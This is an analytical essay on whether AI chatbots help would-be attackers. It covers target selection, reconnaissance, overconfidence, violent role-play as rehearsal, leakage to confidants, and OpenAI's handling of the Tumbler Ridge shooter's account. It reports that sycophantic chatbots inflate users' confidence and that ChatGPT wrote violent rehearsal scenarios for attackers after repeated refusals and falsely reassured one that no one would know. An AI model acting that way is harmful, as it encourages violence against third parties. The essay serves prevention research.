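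Attackers probably choose targets in places they know from their routines. In *Spatial Decision Making of Terrorist Target Selection*, Marchment and Gill (2022) call the places a person knows from daily life their "awareness space", which includes the areas around their home, work, school and former addresses. For example, a right-wing extremist killed two people and injured ten in the United States over three days in 1999. He began around his childhood home, where he had recently returned to live, and then moved on to places at or near the two universities he had attended. Marchment and Gill think even seemingly random attacks far from the attacker's home probably have some connection to the attacker's awareness space.

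However, Marchment and colleagues found that people travelled further if they used a bomb, cared about a single issue, or chose a target with more symbolic value to them. People who had face-to-face contact with a wider network were over four times more likely to travel more than ten miles. Their contacts may have given them ideas or confidence, or more ambitious people may have been more likely to join networks. The result for bombs suggests that low-information attacks are especially local.

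In 2006, the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman offered a more general account, arguing that terrorists, like other criminals, weigh what a target offers against the effort and risk. They listed the features that make a target attractive, and the list is known in the field by its acronym, EVIL DONE. Their purpose was prevention, since a building's owner can change the building much more easily than the police can change a stranger's beliefs.

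Hardly anyone has tested whether attackers choose targets this way, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala's *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* reviewed ten years of research and found a lot of support for the general approach, but problems with data and methods made this particular framework hard to evaluate fully.

Later tests of the framework have had mixed results. British researchers applied it to 184 terrorism cases in the United Kingdom between 2015 and 2021, and much of it fitted them badly. Most of the cases were in Northern Ireland, where attacks are often local, unlike the international terrorism Clarke and Newman had in mind. The framework fitted the 22 cases in Great Britain somewhat better, but that is a small sample, and the researchers had to infer each attacker's thinking afterwards.

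*An empirical test of the EVIL DONE framework for understanding terrorist incidents* found more support for the framework. Across 539 incidents in Iran, attacks on targets with higher scores were more likely to kill someone and caused more casualties. These results are better evidence that the choice of target affects harm than that attackers choose targets as the framework describes. Part of the correlation may also come from the scoring itself, because some of the scored features directly affect how much damage an attack can do.

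CREST doubts that anyone can predict these choices well. Attackers sometimes change their minds at the last minute or take an unexpected opportunity. Some follow moral rules instead of weighing pros and cons. CREST's guide to terrorist decision-making quotes Ann Hansen of the militant group Direct Action, which was considering sabotage of a Canadian power line. The group didn't want to attack the line once it was in service, because blackouts would have hurt ordinary people. An AI assistant that argued the members out of this scruple would have changed their choice of target without telling them anything new about the power line.

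### Who would need help choosing

Help choosing a target adds almost nothing for someone who has resented one person for years. It may also have added little in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker discussed distant buildings with ChatGPT but killed people at home and at the local school.

Studies of attackers are a poor guide to how many potential attackers lack a target, because everyone in them eventually found one. Someone who hates the world in general, never settles on anybody and finally loses interest will not appear in the FBI's files. Indecision keeps such people from attacking, so a chatbot that helped them choose a target would create additional attackers.

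Studies of past attackers can understate how much help with target selection matters, because they leave out people who never found a target. Suppose that 100 people would attack if they had a target. Seventy have one from the start, and 10 of the other 30 find one by themselves. A study of those 80 attackers would find that seven in eight had a target from the start. If chatbots then helped half of the remaining 20 to choose, the number of attackers would rise to 90, an increase of 12.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the undecided group is.

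Some people may have the intent and some of the means to carry out an attack before they have a target. Many of the lone actors in the study by Schuurman and colleagues began to gather weapons before they gave much thought to whom or what they would attack. Other people can suggest a target. According to CREST's guide, people who take no part in a burglary or robbery sometimes spot an opportunity and pass it on to the eventual offender. The Islamic State's online handlers deliberately proposed targets to recruits. An ordinary chatbot might also suggest a name or a place if a user asked it to help think the matter through.

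A grievance can also widen from wanting to punish one person to wanting to punish a whole institution or community, which the FBI treats as a sign of growing danger. If a user already wanted to punish one person at a company over a dismissal, a sycophantic chatbot could encourage them to add targets by agreeing that everyone there shared the blame.

Changing targets can add a lot of harm even if the number of attacks stays the same. If 100 attacks hurt three people each, the total is 300. If advice moved five of those attacks to places where 15 people were hurt, the total would rise by 20 percent to 360. The advice might provide information, or it might only encourage the person to choose the larger of two targets they had already considered.

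Narrowing a grievance can be good for people as well. Someone angry at "the system" has nothing to act on, but if they can trace the problem to a particular decision, they may be able to appeal, complain or call a lawyer. A chatbot that helped them work out what had gone wrong and who could fix it would be doing what a good advice worker does. Early on, that conversation could look much like a dangerous one.

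### Whether AI changes reconnaissance

Reconnaissance means gathering information about a possible target before an attack. There is little doubt that some would-be attackers use AI for this. The dispute is about whether it gives them anything they couldn't get before.

In 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance, as Counter Terror Business reported. In a speech in October 2026, he said MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). Both statements describe attempts, and neither shows that AI improved anyone's plan. McCallum's greatest concern about the misuse of AI was biological weapons.

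Sceptics reply that people have long been able to study a place from home using maps, photographs, news reports and official websites, and that a chatbot only sorts through the same material faster. It also sometimes makes mistakes that a stranger to the place wouldn't notice. On the public evidence so far, the sceptics are probably right. Their case is strongest for simple attacks near the attacker's home, where there is little to look up.

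Still, a large enough gain in efficiency can have the same effect as a new ability. If a task takes 20 hours and a person will spend only two on it, a tool that cuts the time to two hours lets them complete it. The FBI study found that outsiders with no connection to the site were more likely to do research, so they would be the most affected. If AI could make an unfamiliar place feel familiar, attackers might become less limited to the places they know.

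Researchers could test part of this safely. They could ask volunteers to plan a wheelchair user's visit to a museum none of them had seen, give half a chatbot and the other half the ordinary internet, and check the plans against the real building. If both groups' plans were equally accurate but the chatbot group finished sooner, AI would only have saved time. If the internet group couldn't match the chatbot group even with unlimited time, the sceptics would be wrong, at least about that kind of task.

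Another test would compare attackers who used AI with similar attackers who didn't, to see whether the AI users struck farther from home or chose places they had no connection to. Suppose 70 percent of non-users attacked within five miles of home, as in the European data, but only 50 percent of AI users did. Researchers would need about 93 attacks in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Lone actors completed 12 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025. At that rate, collecting enough cases would take more than 15 years.

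Individual chat logs could provide evidence much sooner. The strongest evidence would be a log in which an attacker relied on something that the chatbot had worked out and that the attacker could not realistically have found or worked out alone. A log in which the chatbot was the first to name the eventual target would instead be evidence that the chatbot influenced the attacker's choice, even if every fact in the conversation was already public.

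## Confidence and rehearsal

Planning confidence is a person's belief that they can carry out an attack. It includes believing that the plan would work and that they would go through with it. Either belief can be wrong, so planning confidence differs from actual ability.

Someone considering a simple attack mainly doubts whether they have the nerve to carry it out. A chatbot could reduce that doubt by telling them that they are capable and brave, or by helping them imagine the attack so often that it feels familiar. There is some evidence on both, but nearly all of it comes from people doing ordinary, lawful things.

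### Doubt and nerve in terrorists' memoirs

In *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk*, Gill, Marchment and colleagues (2020) searched terrorists' autobiographies for evidence of how the writers weighed risks and what they felt. The researchers read more than 80, according to their summary for CREST. Many of the writers remembered planning as frightening, and described doubt, stress, paranoia and frayed nerves. During the attacks, some had shaking hands or a pounding heart.

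Fear didn't always stop attackers. Michael Stone, a Northern Irish loyalist who attacked a republican funeral in Belfast in 1988, thought the odds were at least 60 to 40 against him and decided the risk was worth it. Confidence probably makes an attack more likely, but people who want the result badly enough can attack without expecting to succeed.

Confidence also depended on things other than skill. Gerry Bradley of the IRA recalled that his side regularly cancelled operations because of surveillance helicopters. Gill and colleagues conclude that what attackers believe about security matters more than its mere presence. If so, a false belief that nobody is watching could embolden someone as much as a true one. ChatGPT gave the Tumbler Ridge attacker that kind of reassurance when it told her no one would know what she said.

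Ann Hansen, the Direct Action member who had scruples about blackouts, wrote that a "steady diet of small illegal activities" had made her more confident of getting away with things. She stopped imagining a police officer behind every obstacle and began to feel relaxed. Ordinary offenders who haven't been caught also become more confident. Hansen gained her confidence by breaking the law and going unpunished. A conversation doesn't provide that experience, which is a reason to expect a chatbot to have a weaker effect on a person's confidence.

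Memoirs are also a biased source. Most of their writers acted, survived and wanted to explain themselves. People who lost their nerve had much less to write about, so the memoirs can't show how often doubt prevents an attack. Several of the writers CREST quotes also belonged to organisations, where comrades could steady them.

### Whether AI makes people overrate themselves

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic questions from a law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each question. On average, they got 13 right, about three more than people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study, but thought they had got 16.5 right.

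Before they started, the participants predicted that they would get 16 questions right with AI and fewer than 12 without it. Most of the overestimate therefore existed before they used ChatGPT, and answering 20 questions did not correct it. Someone who already believes that chatbots are nearly infallible might feel more capable of an attack just from having access to one.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a second experiment by the same team, with 452 people, that also found substantial overestimation. The researchers promised extra pay to participants who judged their own performance accurately, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Most people rarely asked ChatGPT more than once per question, so they had little chance to notice its mistakes.

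Those experiments used an ordinary chatbot. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, tested deliberate flattery in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their views, or one that questioned them, while a comparison group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

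In one study, people who had brief conversations with a flattering chatbot were more certain of their political views and more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The higher self-ratings are the study's closest result to confidence in one's ability to plan an attack, though feeling cleverer than other people is still very different from believing oneself able to kill.

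The third experiment separated the effects of flattery and one-sided facts. The facts accounted for most of the increase in certainty, while flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. By analogy, a would-be attacker might gain more confidence from a list of reasons why the plan would work than from praise. The list would take the form of information, but it could raise the attacker's confidence even if it contained nothing new to them.

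*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests how a chatbot could produce this effect without saying anything false. In the study, people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot behaved just like one the researchers had told to give examples that fit the user's guess. People who instead saw random examples of the true rule kept seeing numbers that didn't fit their guess. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad plan could similarly hear only true statements that favour it.

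Other experiments are less worrying. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with an ordinary chatbot, a mildly or strongly sycophantic one, or one that put accuracy before agreement. The sycophantic chatbots did not raise people's confidence significantly more than the ordinary one did. The accuracy-first chatbot was more likely than the ordinary one to lower it.

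The ordinary chatbot may already have been so agreeable that more flattery made little difference. On one standard test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.5 percent for the strongly sycophantic version and 54.8 percent for the accuracy-first one. With about 50 people in each group, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice moved their 1,500 participants away from their first leanings, on average across 30 kinds of decision. This happened even though the AI flattered participants and offered more arguments for what they already preferred, and most of the experts surveyed had not expected it. A few opposing arguments may be enough to unsettle someone who had heard none. A chatbot that flattered a would-be attacker but also mentioned prison might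 still put them off.

An attacker also has to act without a chatbot's help. Koch cites a field experiment with 994 students in which practising with a basic AI tutor improved their results by 48 percent. When the researchers took the tutor away, those students did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that the students hadn't noticed their decline, and that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they won't have in the test.

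The most relevant finding may be what Koch calls confidence transfer. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and it stayed high after the AI was gone. Quick feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and someone planning a first attack gets no feedback until the day of the attack.

Real conversations can contain far more flattery than these experiments did. Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from people whom chatbots had harmed. In those logs, 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and 3.6 percent told users that other people admired them. Such messages could plausibly make an isolated person feel capable of something extraordinary, but the study didn't measure how capable users felt.

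It is fairly well established that people overestimate how well they do with AI on reasoning tests, and that flattery can make them surer of their opinions. None of these experiments asked anyone to do something frightening, so they don't show whether a chatbot can give someone the nerve to do it.

### What false confidence would do to attacks

False confidence could lead someone to attempt an attack they would not otherwise have tried. It could also make the attempt fail, because a person who overrates their plan has less reason to check it, practise or avoid notice.

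In the earlier worked example, half of the 95 attackers succeeded. Suppose that false confidence adds 19 less competent attackers, of whom only a quarter succeed. Completed attacks would rise from 47.5 to about 52. The increase would disappear if false confidence also made the original 95 careless enough to lower their success rate from 50 to 45 percent.

Overconfidence may lead more people to attack, but it can reduce the number of completed attacks only if people who would have attacked anyway do worse. A stabbing takes little preparation, so overconfidence would probably cause more attacks than it spoiled. The opposite could easily be true of bombings, because an overconfident person's mistake can ruin the device.

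False confidence could save lives if it led an attacker to choose a method they couldn't carry out. If a chatbot wrongly persuaded someone planning a knife attack that they could build a bomb, the police would have more time to find them and the attack would be more likely to fail. But the next person the chatbot flattered might be able to build one. A company can't rely on its model's bad advice as a safeguard, particularly as models improve.

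These two effects also make overconfidence hard to see in an uplift trial. Someone who gained confidence but no skill would get the same score as before. A trial would detect the change only if it also recorded confidence, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Telling rehearsal from fantasy and fiction

Rehearsal means repeatedly imagining or acting out an attack, which may make carrying it out feel familiar. Fantasy, fiction and venting can look the same on a screen. Someone who fantasizes imagines violence without meaning to commit it, and a fiction writer invents violence for a story. Someone who is venting may try to calm down by describing what they would like to do to their boss.

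Fiction and rehearsal differ in purpose, and the purpose can change. A story may begin as entertainment and become practice after its author loses a job. Rehearsal is more likely if the user keeps returning to the same attack, is always the attacker, uses a real place and real people, and alters the details to fit their actual circumstances. None of these signs is proof, because novelists use real towns and angry people picture themselves as attackers. Steps outside the conversation, such as getting a weapon, are much stronger evidence.

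The Tumbler Ridge conversations show how fiction and rehearsal can overlap. According to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026), the amended complaint alleges that the shooter repeatedly asked ChatGPT for stories in which she committed gun violence, and that it wrote them in the months before the attack. One story was about a mass shooting in a mall. The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) reports dozens of chats in which she made violent plans, acted out a mass shooting or imagined one. ChatGPT sometimes refused, but she persisted until it complied.

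The stories are better described as rehearsal than fiction, because she was the killer in them and asked for them so many times. It is still unclear whether they made the attack easier for her. She may have asked for them because she had already decided to kill.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between two kinds of violent thought. Aggressive intrusive thoughts are unwanted, and researchers mostly study them in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who are often horrified by them. Aggressive scripts are mental outlines of how a violent encounter would go, and researchers mostly study them in people who have been violent. In *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts*, Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues (2022) argue that professionals are premature in assuming the two imply very different risks, because the concepts overlap and hardly anyone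 has studied them together.

A chatbot that treated every violent thought as a threat would frighten many people who pose no danger. Someone with an unwanted violent thought may need to hear that having it doesn't make them a killer. That reassurance was wrong for the Tumbler Ridge attacker once she told ChatGPT that she enjoyed the thoughts.

### How common violent thoughts are

*Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a study of a questionnaire on violent thoughts, defines them as thoughts, fantasies or daydreams of harming other people, as distinct from threats and plans. Every row of the table except the last comes from earlier research cited in that study. The last comes from *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male*, a psychiatric case report, which cites an analysis of American hospital data.

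| Group | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US undergraduates | Ever having thought about killing someone | 68% |
| Young people in Switzerland | Ever having thought about violent revenge | 36% |
| Young people in Switzerland | Ever having thought about humiliating someone they despised | 37% |
| Young Americans at high clinical risk of psychosis | Violent thoughts | 32.5% |
| US emergency department records | Homicidal thoughts | 0.25% |

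The first and last figures differ so much partly because one covers a whole lifetime and the other covers what hospital staff learned and wrote down. "Homicidal ideation" can also mean anything from a vague idea to a detailed plan.

A thought that most people have had is almost useless for finding attackers. If 68% of students have thought about killing someone, learning that a particular student has had that thought raises the estimated risk by a factor of at most 1 / 0.68, or about 1.5, even if every future attacker has had it too. For a risk as low as one in a million, that increase makes no practical difference.

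Frequent, detailed violent fantasies may be more informative. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* notes that people with more violent thoughts also tend to be more aggressive and hostile and to dwell more on their anger. But the studies it cites measured the thoughts and the aggression at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Being bullied predicts later increases in violent thoughts, and the typical fantasy is a response to a threat or humiliation, so some people who imagine revenge are victims who need help.

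The offender research concerns sexual violence, which may work differently. According to *Links between Aggressive Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Coercion*, 50 to 80 percent of men convicted of sexual offences reported fantasies about sexual assault and violence. In samples of the general public, 8 to 38 percent reported fantasies about coercing or raping someone. The fantasies were between 1.3 and 10 times as common among the offenders, depending on which figures one compares.

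The offenders' fantasies matched features of their crimes, and some researchers have called such fantasies "cognitive try-outs", an idea close to rehearsal. But the men described their fantasies after conviction, so memories of the crime could have shaped their accounts. Sexual arousal also directly rewards this kind of fantasy, and a fantasy about stabbing strangers may not have that reward.

### Release or reinforcement

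Whether a chatbot should play along with violent fantasies depends partly on how imagining violence affects people, which has long been disputed. On the release view, it lets anger out and leaves less for real life. On the reinforcement view, each repetition keeps the grievance fresh and makes violence come to mind more easily.

Experiments on ordinary anger suggest that venting reinforces it. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), the psychologist Brad Bushman made 600 students angry by having someone criticise their essays. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and some sat quietly. Those who had thought about the critic ended up the angriest and the most aggressive towards that person, while those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive.

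The experiment counts against advising people to vent, but it lasted minutes and involved an insult from a stranger, so it doesn't show that every conversation about anger makes things worse. Unlike hitting a bag while brooding, talking can also help a person understand what happened or see another way out. It may matter whether a conversation moves on from the grievance or keeps going over it. Role-playing revenge on the same person every night looks more like brooding.

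Venting could still help some people. Bushman's averages show at most that it made the students angrier as a group, and a few of them may have felt better for it. A company could check by adapting the dissuasion test described earlier, comparing users whose violent stories a chatbot continues with users for whom it changes the subject. An ethics board might well refuse to let the chatbot continue the stories, though.

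### From imagining an act to doing it

Imagining an ordinary act can make people more likely to do it. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter showed this in a 1982 study of cable television, then a new product. Some householders in Arizona heard about its benefits, and others had to imagine themselves enjoying them. About 47 percent of the second group later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of the first.

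The householders had no reason to feel guilty about subscribing to cable, which was legal and pleasant. But someone who imagines killing a person may also imagine the victim's face, being arrested or their own mother finding out. *Childhood Risk Factors* quotes an evolutionary theory that violent thoughts help people "rehearse scenarios" and "calculate consequences" as well as motivating them to act. A person who calculated the consequences properly would usually decide not to act.

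The effect of imagining an attack with a chatbot may therefore depend on what the chatbot writes. A sycophantic model would tend to write what the user wanted, perhaps an attack that goes smoothly and makes the attacker famous. Such a story would be poor practice, because real attacks seldom go as the attacker hopes, but it could still make the user more confident. A story that included grieving families and a long prison sentence might instead make the user more reluctant. This possibility seems worth testing, but it probably does not justify writing such stories for people in crisis.

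People could rehearse violence before chatbots existed, by imagining it alone or writing about it in a notebook. A chatbot responds at once, supplies the next event and can keep going for hours. Using one takes less effort than writing, so a person might rehearse more often and in greater detail. Any effect of this extra repetition on behaviour is speculative.

Researchers could study the general mechanism with a harmless act that people find frightening, such as giving a speech. Volunteers would use a chatbot to role-play a speech that went well, role-play one with realistic setbacks, or talk about something else. The researchers would record how confident the volunteers felt, whether they turned up to give the speech, and how well they spoke. If the flattering version made more people turn up without improving their speeches, it would have raised confidence but not ability. Researchers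 could still infer little about killing from the result, because moral reluctance matters there as well as nerve.

### The Texas teenager

The hardest case to interpret is one in which no attack is known to have occurred. On 2 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal described a Texas teenager who may have been planning to attack his school. According to the Journal's account, as relayed by Mother Jones, he had ChatGPT create scenarios in hours-long sessions in which he entered the school, met particular victims and opened fire. He also asked for tactical information. OpenAI's leaders discussed his case and chose not to contact the authorities. As far as the company is aware, he has not committed any violence since.

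These scenarios look more like rehearsal than fiction by the signs listed above. He was the attacker in them, the school was apparently his own, and he returned to the subject at length. If such sessions usually led to violence, he would probably have attacked someone, but a single case can't show what usually happens.

Several explanations fit the public facts. He may never have meant to do it. The sessions may have satisfied him, as the release view would predict. He may have meant to do it, and the sessions may have pushed him closer, until a parent, a friend or a change in his life stopped him. Or he may still be thinking about it. Even his good record since then is uncertain, because OpenAI might not know about a fight, a threat or an arrest under another name.

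Two other cases ended in killings. The Tumbler Ridge attacker went through similar scenarios in dozens of chats. *Teen Uses ChatGPT to Plan Family Murders in Massachusetts* (OECD, 2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, reports that prosecutors allege a 17-year-old used ChatGPT to generate violent scenarios before killing his mother and younger brother. Reporters and prosecutors learned about those conversations because people died. The Texas conversations became public only because someone disclosed OpenAI's internal discussions. There could be thousands of similar users nobody has heard of.

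Suppose that 5,000 users a year spend hours on such scenarios and two of them attack. The risk for each user would be 1 in 2,500, far above that of the general population, yet 4,998 would hurt nobody. If there were only 50 such users, the same two attacks would mean a risk of 1 in 25. OpenAI could count these users, and we would learn more from that count about how dangerous the behaviour is than from further details of the Texas case. We still would not know whether the role-play caused the attacks, since people who are already dangerous may be more drawn to it.

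The boy's full log could narrow down the explanations for his case. If the scenarios grew more realistic and he began to mention real preparations, rehearsal would be the best description. If he lost interest, or wrote that he felt calmer and stayed away from the subject for months, release would be more plausible. His replies to any objections from ChatGPT would be especially useful because they might show whether he had doubts.

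Young attackers often have doubts. A threat assessment expert who reviewed a journalist's simulated planning conversation with ChatGPT told Mother Jones that almost nothing in ChatGPT's replies addressed any mixed feelings the user might have. The expert advises anyone talking to a vulnerable young person to ask what is wrong, show that they care and urge the young person to tell an adult. A chatbot could do that during a role-play without first deciding whether the role-play was fantasy or rehearsal.

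## Leakage: who hears about a planned attack

Leakage is a would-be attacker's disclosure of violent intent to someone else before the attack. It can be a threat, a boast, a hint or a full account of the plan, and it is sometimes accidental. The FBI profiler Mary Ellen O'Toole introduced the idea in a 2000 study of school violence.

Leakage matters most for simple attacks. They leave fewer other traces than a bomb plot, so what other people hear may be the only warning. Chatbots could make such warnings rarer, or the company running the chatbot could receive one.

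### How often attackers tell someone

The best-known figures come from a 2014 study by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert of 119 people who carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 79 percent of cases, other people knew of the person's extremist ideology. In 64 percent, family or friends knew that the person intended to take part in terrorism, and in 58 percent, others knew specifics of the preparation.

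*An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) reports similar results from later work. Eighty-six percent of the lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues had told somebody about their extremist convictions. In a 2016 study by Meloy and Gill, 85 percent of 111 lone actors had leaked. Gill worked on both of these studies and the earlier one, so the three aren't independent.

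The 79 percent figure is the least useful for prevention, because most people with extreme beliefs never act on them. The other two figures describe real warnings of an attack, which often came early. Schuurman and colleagues found that other preparations often began only after leakage had started.

Rose and Morrison looked more closely at what people leak, using court records and news reports on 31 people convicted in the United States over IS-inspired plots between 2014 and 2019. Twelve had acted alone, and the rest had worked in pairs or threes. Twenty-six had leaked something.

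| What they leaked | How many of the 26 | Most common audience | How many did so online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for IS or for violence | 23 | The public | 18 of 23 |
| Intent to attack | 25 | People they took for IS sympathisers | 11 of 25 |
| Specifics of the plan | 20 | People they took for IS sympathisers | 7 of 20 |

These people declared their support in public but mostly shared their plans only with people they expected to approve. Only ten of the 26 leaked anything to family or friends, a far smaller share than in the 2014 study. One leaked to someone known to be in law enforcement.

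Many of the supposed sympathisers worked for the FBI. Twenty-two of the 26 leakers had talked to an undercover agent or informant, while none of the five non-leakers had. Rose and Morrison would still count 22 of the 31 as leakers if they excluded everything said to supposed sympathisers, on the grounds that telling an accomplice is planning rather than leakage.

Two of the 26 leakers (7.7 percent) began their attack, compared with three of the five who told nobody (60 percent). This is what we would expect if leakage gets people caught, but the comparison is based on only five attacks. Everyone in the sample had been convicted, so it excludes attackers who died, including any who had told others beforehand. The sample includes only two planned stabbings and two planned vehicle attacks, too few to show whether people leak less before simple attacks.

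Leakage is also better at drawing attention to someone than at showing how dangerous they are. Meloy and colleagues compared school shooters with other students who had caused concern. Five of eight warning behaviours were significantly more common among the shooters, but leakage was not one of them. The other students had probably caused concern partly because of things they had said.

### The replaced confidant

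The replaced-confidant hypothesis is that some people who would have told a friend about a planned attack now tell a chatbot instead, so fewer people can object to the plan or report it. Varga's "invisibility" mechanism is a version of this. He argues that in every case where the authorities disrupted someone's radicalisation, somebody had been able to see part of it. One of the Tumbler Ridge complaints calls ChatGPT a "trusted confidante".

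The hypothesis holds only if people who confide in a chatbot then don't tell the people they would otherwise have told. There is hardly any evidence on whether this happens. The Tumbler Ridge attacker told both ChatGPT and a friend.

People's reasons for leaking should affect which leaks a chatbot can replace. Rose and Morrison suggest that some people leak to frighten the public or become infamous, while others leak because they are anxious about their plan or need practical help. A chatbot can respond to anxiety and answer questions, but it can't be frightened or make anyone famous. Public boasts would therefore probably continue, while private talk about doubts and plans might stop. Losing the private talk would hurt prevention more than losing the boasts, because it reveals most of the intent and the specifics.

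Suppose, for illustration, that a would-be attacker tells three people, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of stopping the attack. The chance that at least one of them stops it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. That chance falls to 36 percent if a chatbot replaces one of the three, and to zero if it replaces all three.

Real confidants don't act independently. Rose and Morrison point to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present and doing nothing. Someone who knows that several friends have heard the same threat may leave the call to one of them, as bystanders in the FBI's cases may have done. Losing one of three confidants would then matter less than the arithmetic suggests, though losing an only confidant would matter just as much.

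A confidant can also argue against an attack. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively, but its own totals also leave out how many refusals concerned violence and what the other replies contained. If the totals are accurate, ChatGPT objected far more often than most friends would have. She could ignore those objections without consequence because ChatGPT could not visit her home or tell a teacher.

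### The company as a witness

Chatbots might instead make planned attacks easier to discover. A friend may remember a threat vaguely, take it for a joke or keep quiet out of loyalty. A company can have the exact words, with dates, and owes the user no such loyalty. In 36 percent of Gill, Horgan and Deckert's cases, there was no sign that family or friends knew of the intent. If someone like that confided in a chatbot, the company would have a record of the plan, and the chatbot would not be taking the place of a friend or relative who would otherwise have heard it.

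A record is useful only if someone acts on it. Suppose software detects 90 percent of would-be attackers who reveal their plans, reviewers recognise 80 percent of those as serious, the company reports half of the serious ones, and the police stop half of the people reported. The company would stop 18 percent of the attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), a slightly smaller share than one of the friends would stop in the earlier example. Better software could add at most two percentage points, while reporting every serious case would double the share to 36 percent.

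There may also be no witness. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer leaves no record with a company, and some commercial services may keep few records or review few of the ones they keep.

Even when a company has the record, it may not share it, as in British Columbia's dispute with OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge chat history. The province's independent privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents for a separate investigation. OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Such disputes delay efforts to learn from the attack.

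### What data would decide between them

Researchers could repeat the 2014 study with recent cases. If family and friends knew of the intent in, say, 45 percent of cases instead of 64, and the drop was mostly among people who had confided in chatbots, that would support the replacement hypothesis. The study would need to include foiled plots, because people who leak their plans are probably stopped more often. It should also count the cases in which a company knew, because prevention might not suffer if companies learned of the plans that friends no longer heard about.

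Dated messages would help show which hypothesis fits an individual case. Someone who regularly told a friend about violent plans, then began telling a chatbot and stopped telling the friend, would fit the replacement hypothesis, while someone who had never told anybody before the chatbot would fit the new-witness hypothesis. Threat assessment teams could gather similar evidence by asking the people they assess whom they told first and whether they had considered telling anyone else.

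Researchers would have to allow for bias in the evidence, because a chat log preserves every threat while a spoken remark may leave no trace. Leaks to chatbots could therefore appear to be replacing leaks to people only because investigators find more of the chatbot leaks.

Companies would have to supply the remaining data: how many users disclosed violent plans, how many of those users the company reported, how long before a planned attack it reported them, and what the police found. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

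### How OpenAI handled the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the future attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to the news reports and lawsuits that Varga summarises. A safety team reportedly reviewed the conversations. The lawsuits allege that several employees recommended contacting Canadian police, and that company leaders decided the conversations did not show an "imminent and credible" risk. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

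She opened a second account and continued. On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, she killed eight people.

British Columbia's suit also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that survivors accuse the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. No court has tested these accounts.

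The undisputed facts give mixed support to the new-witness hypothesis. The software found the account months before the attack, so OpenAI was a witness. But OpenAI did not pass the warning on, and banning the account did not stop its user. Nobody can know what a report would have achieved. Police might have visited, found nothing they could act on and left. They might also have found weapons or alerted her school, and eight months would have been plenty of time for either.

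OpenAI later changed its referral protocol and said that it would report the same account if it discovered it today.

### Referral rules and legal duties

An earlier OpenAI statement, described in CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, already allowed for human review and police referrals in extreme cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the current process. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. A small number go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

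The complaints attribute the same phrase to the June 2025 decision. The April rules add that a case can meet the threshold even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. Outsiders can't see how reviewers apply this flexibility, which will matter more than the wording. OpenAI also says it tries to ban a user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones, which did not happen in the Tumbler Ridge case.

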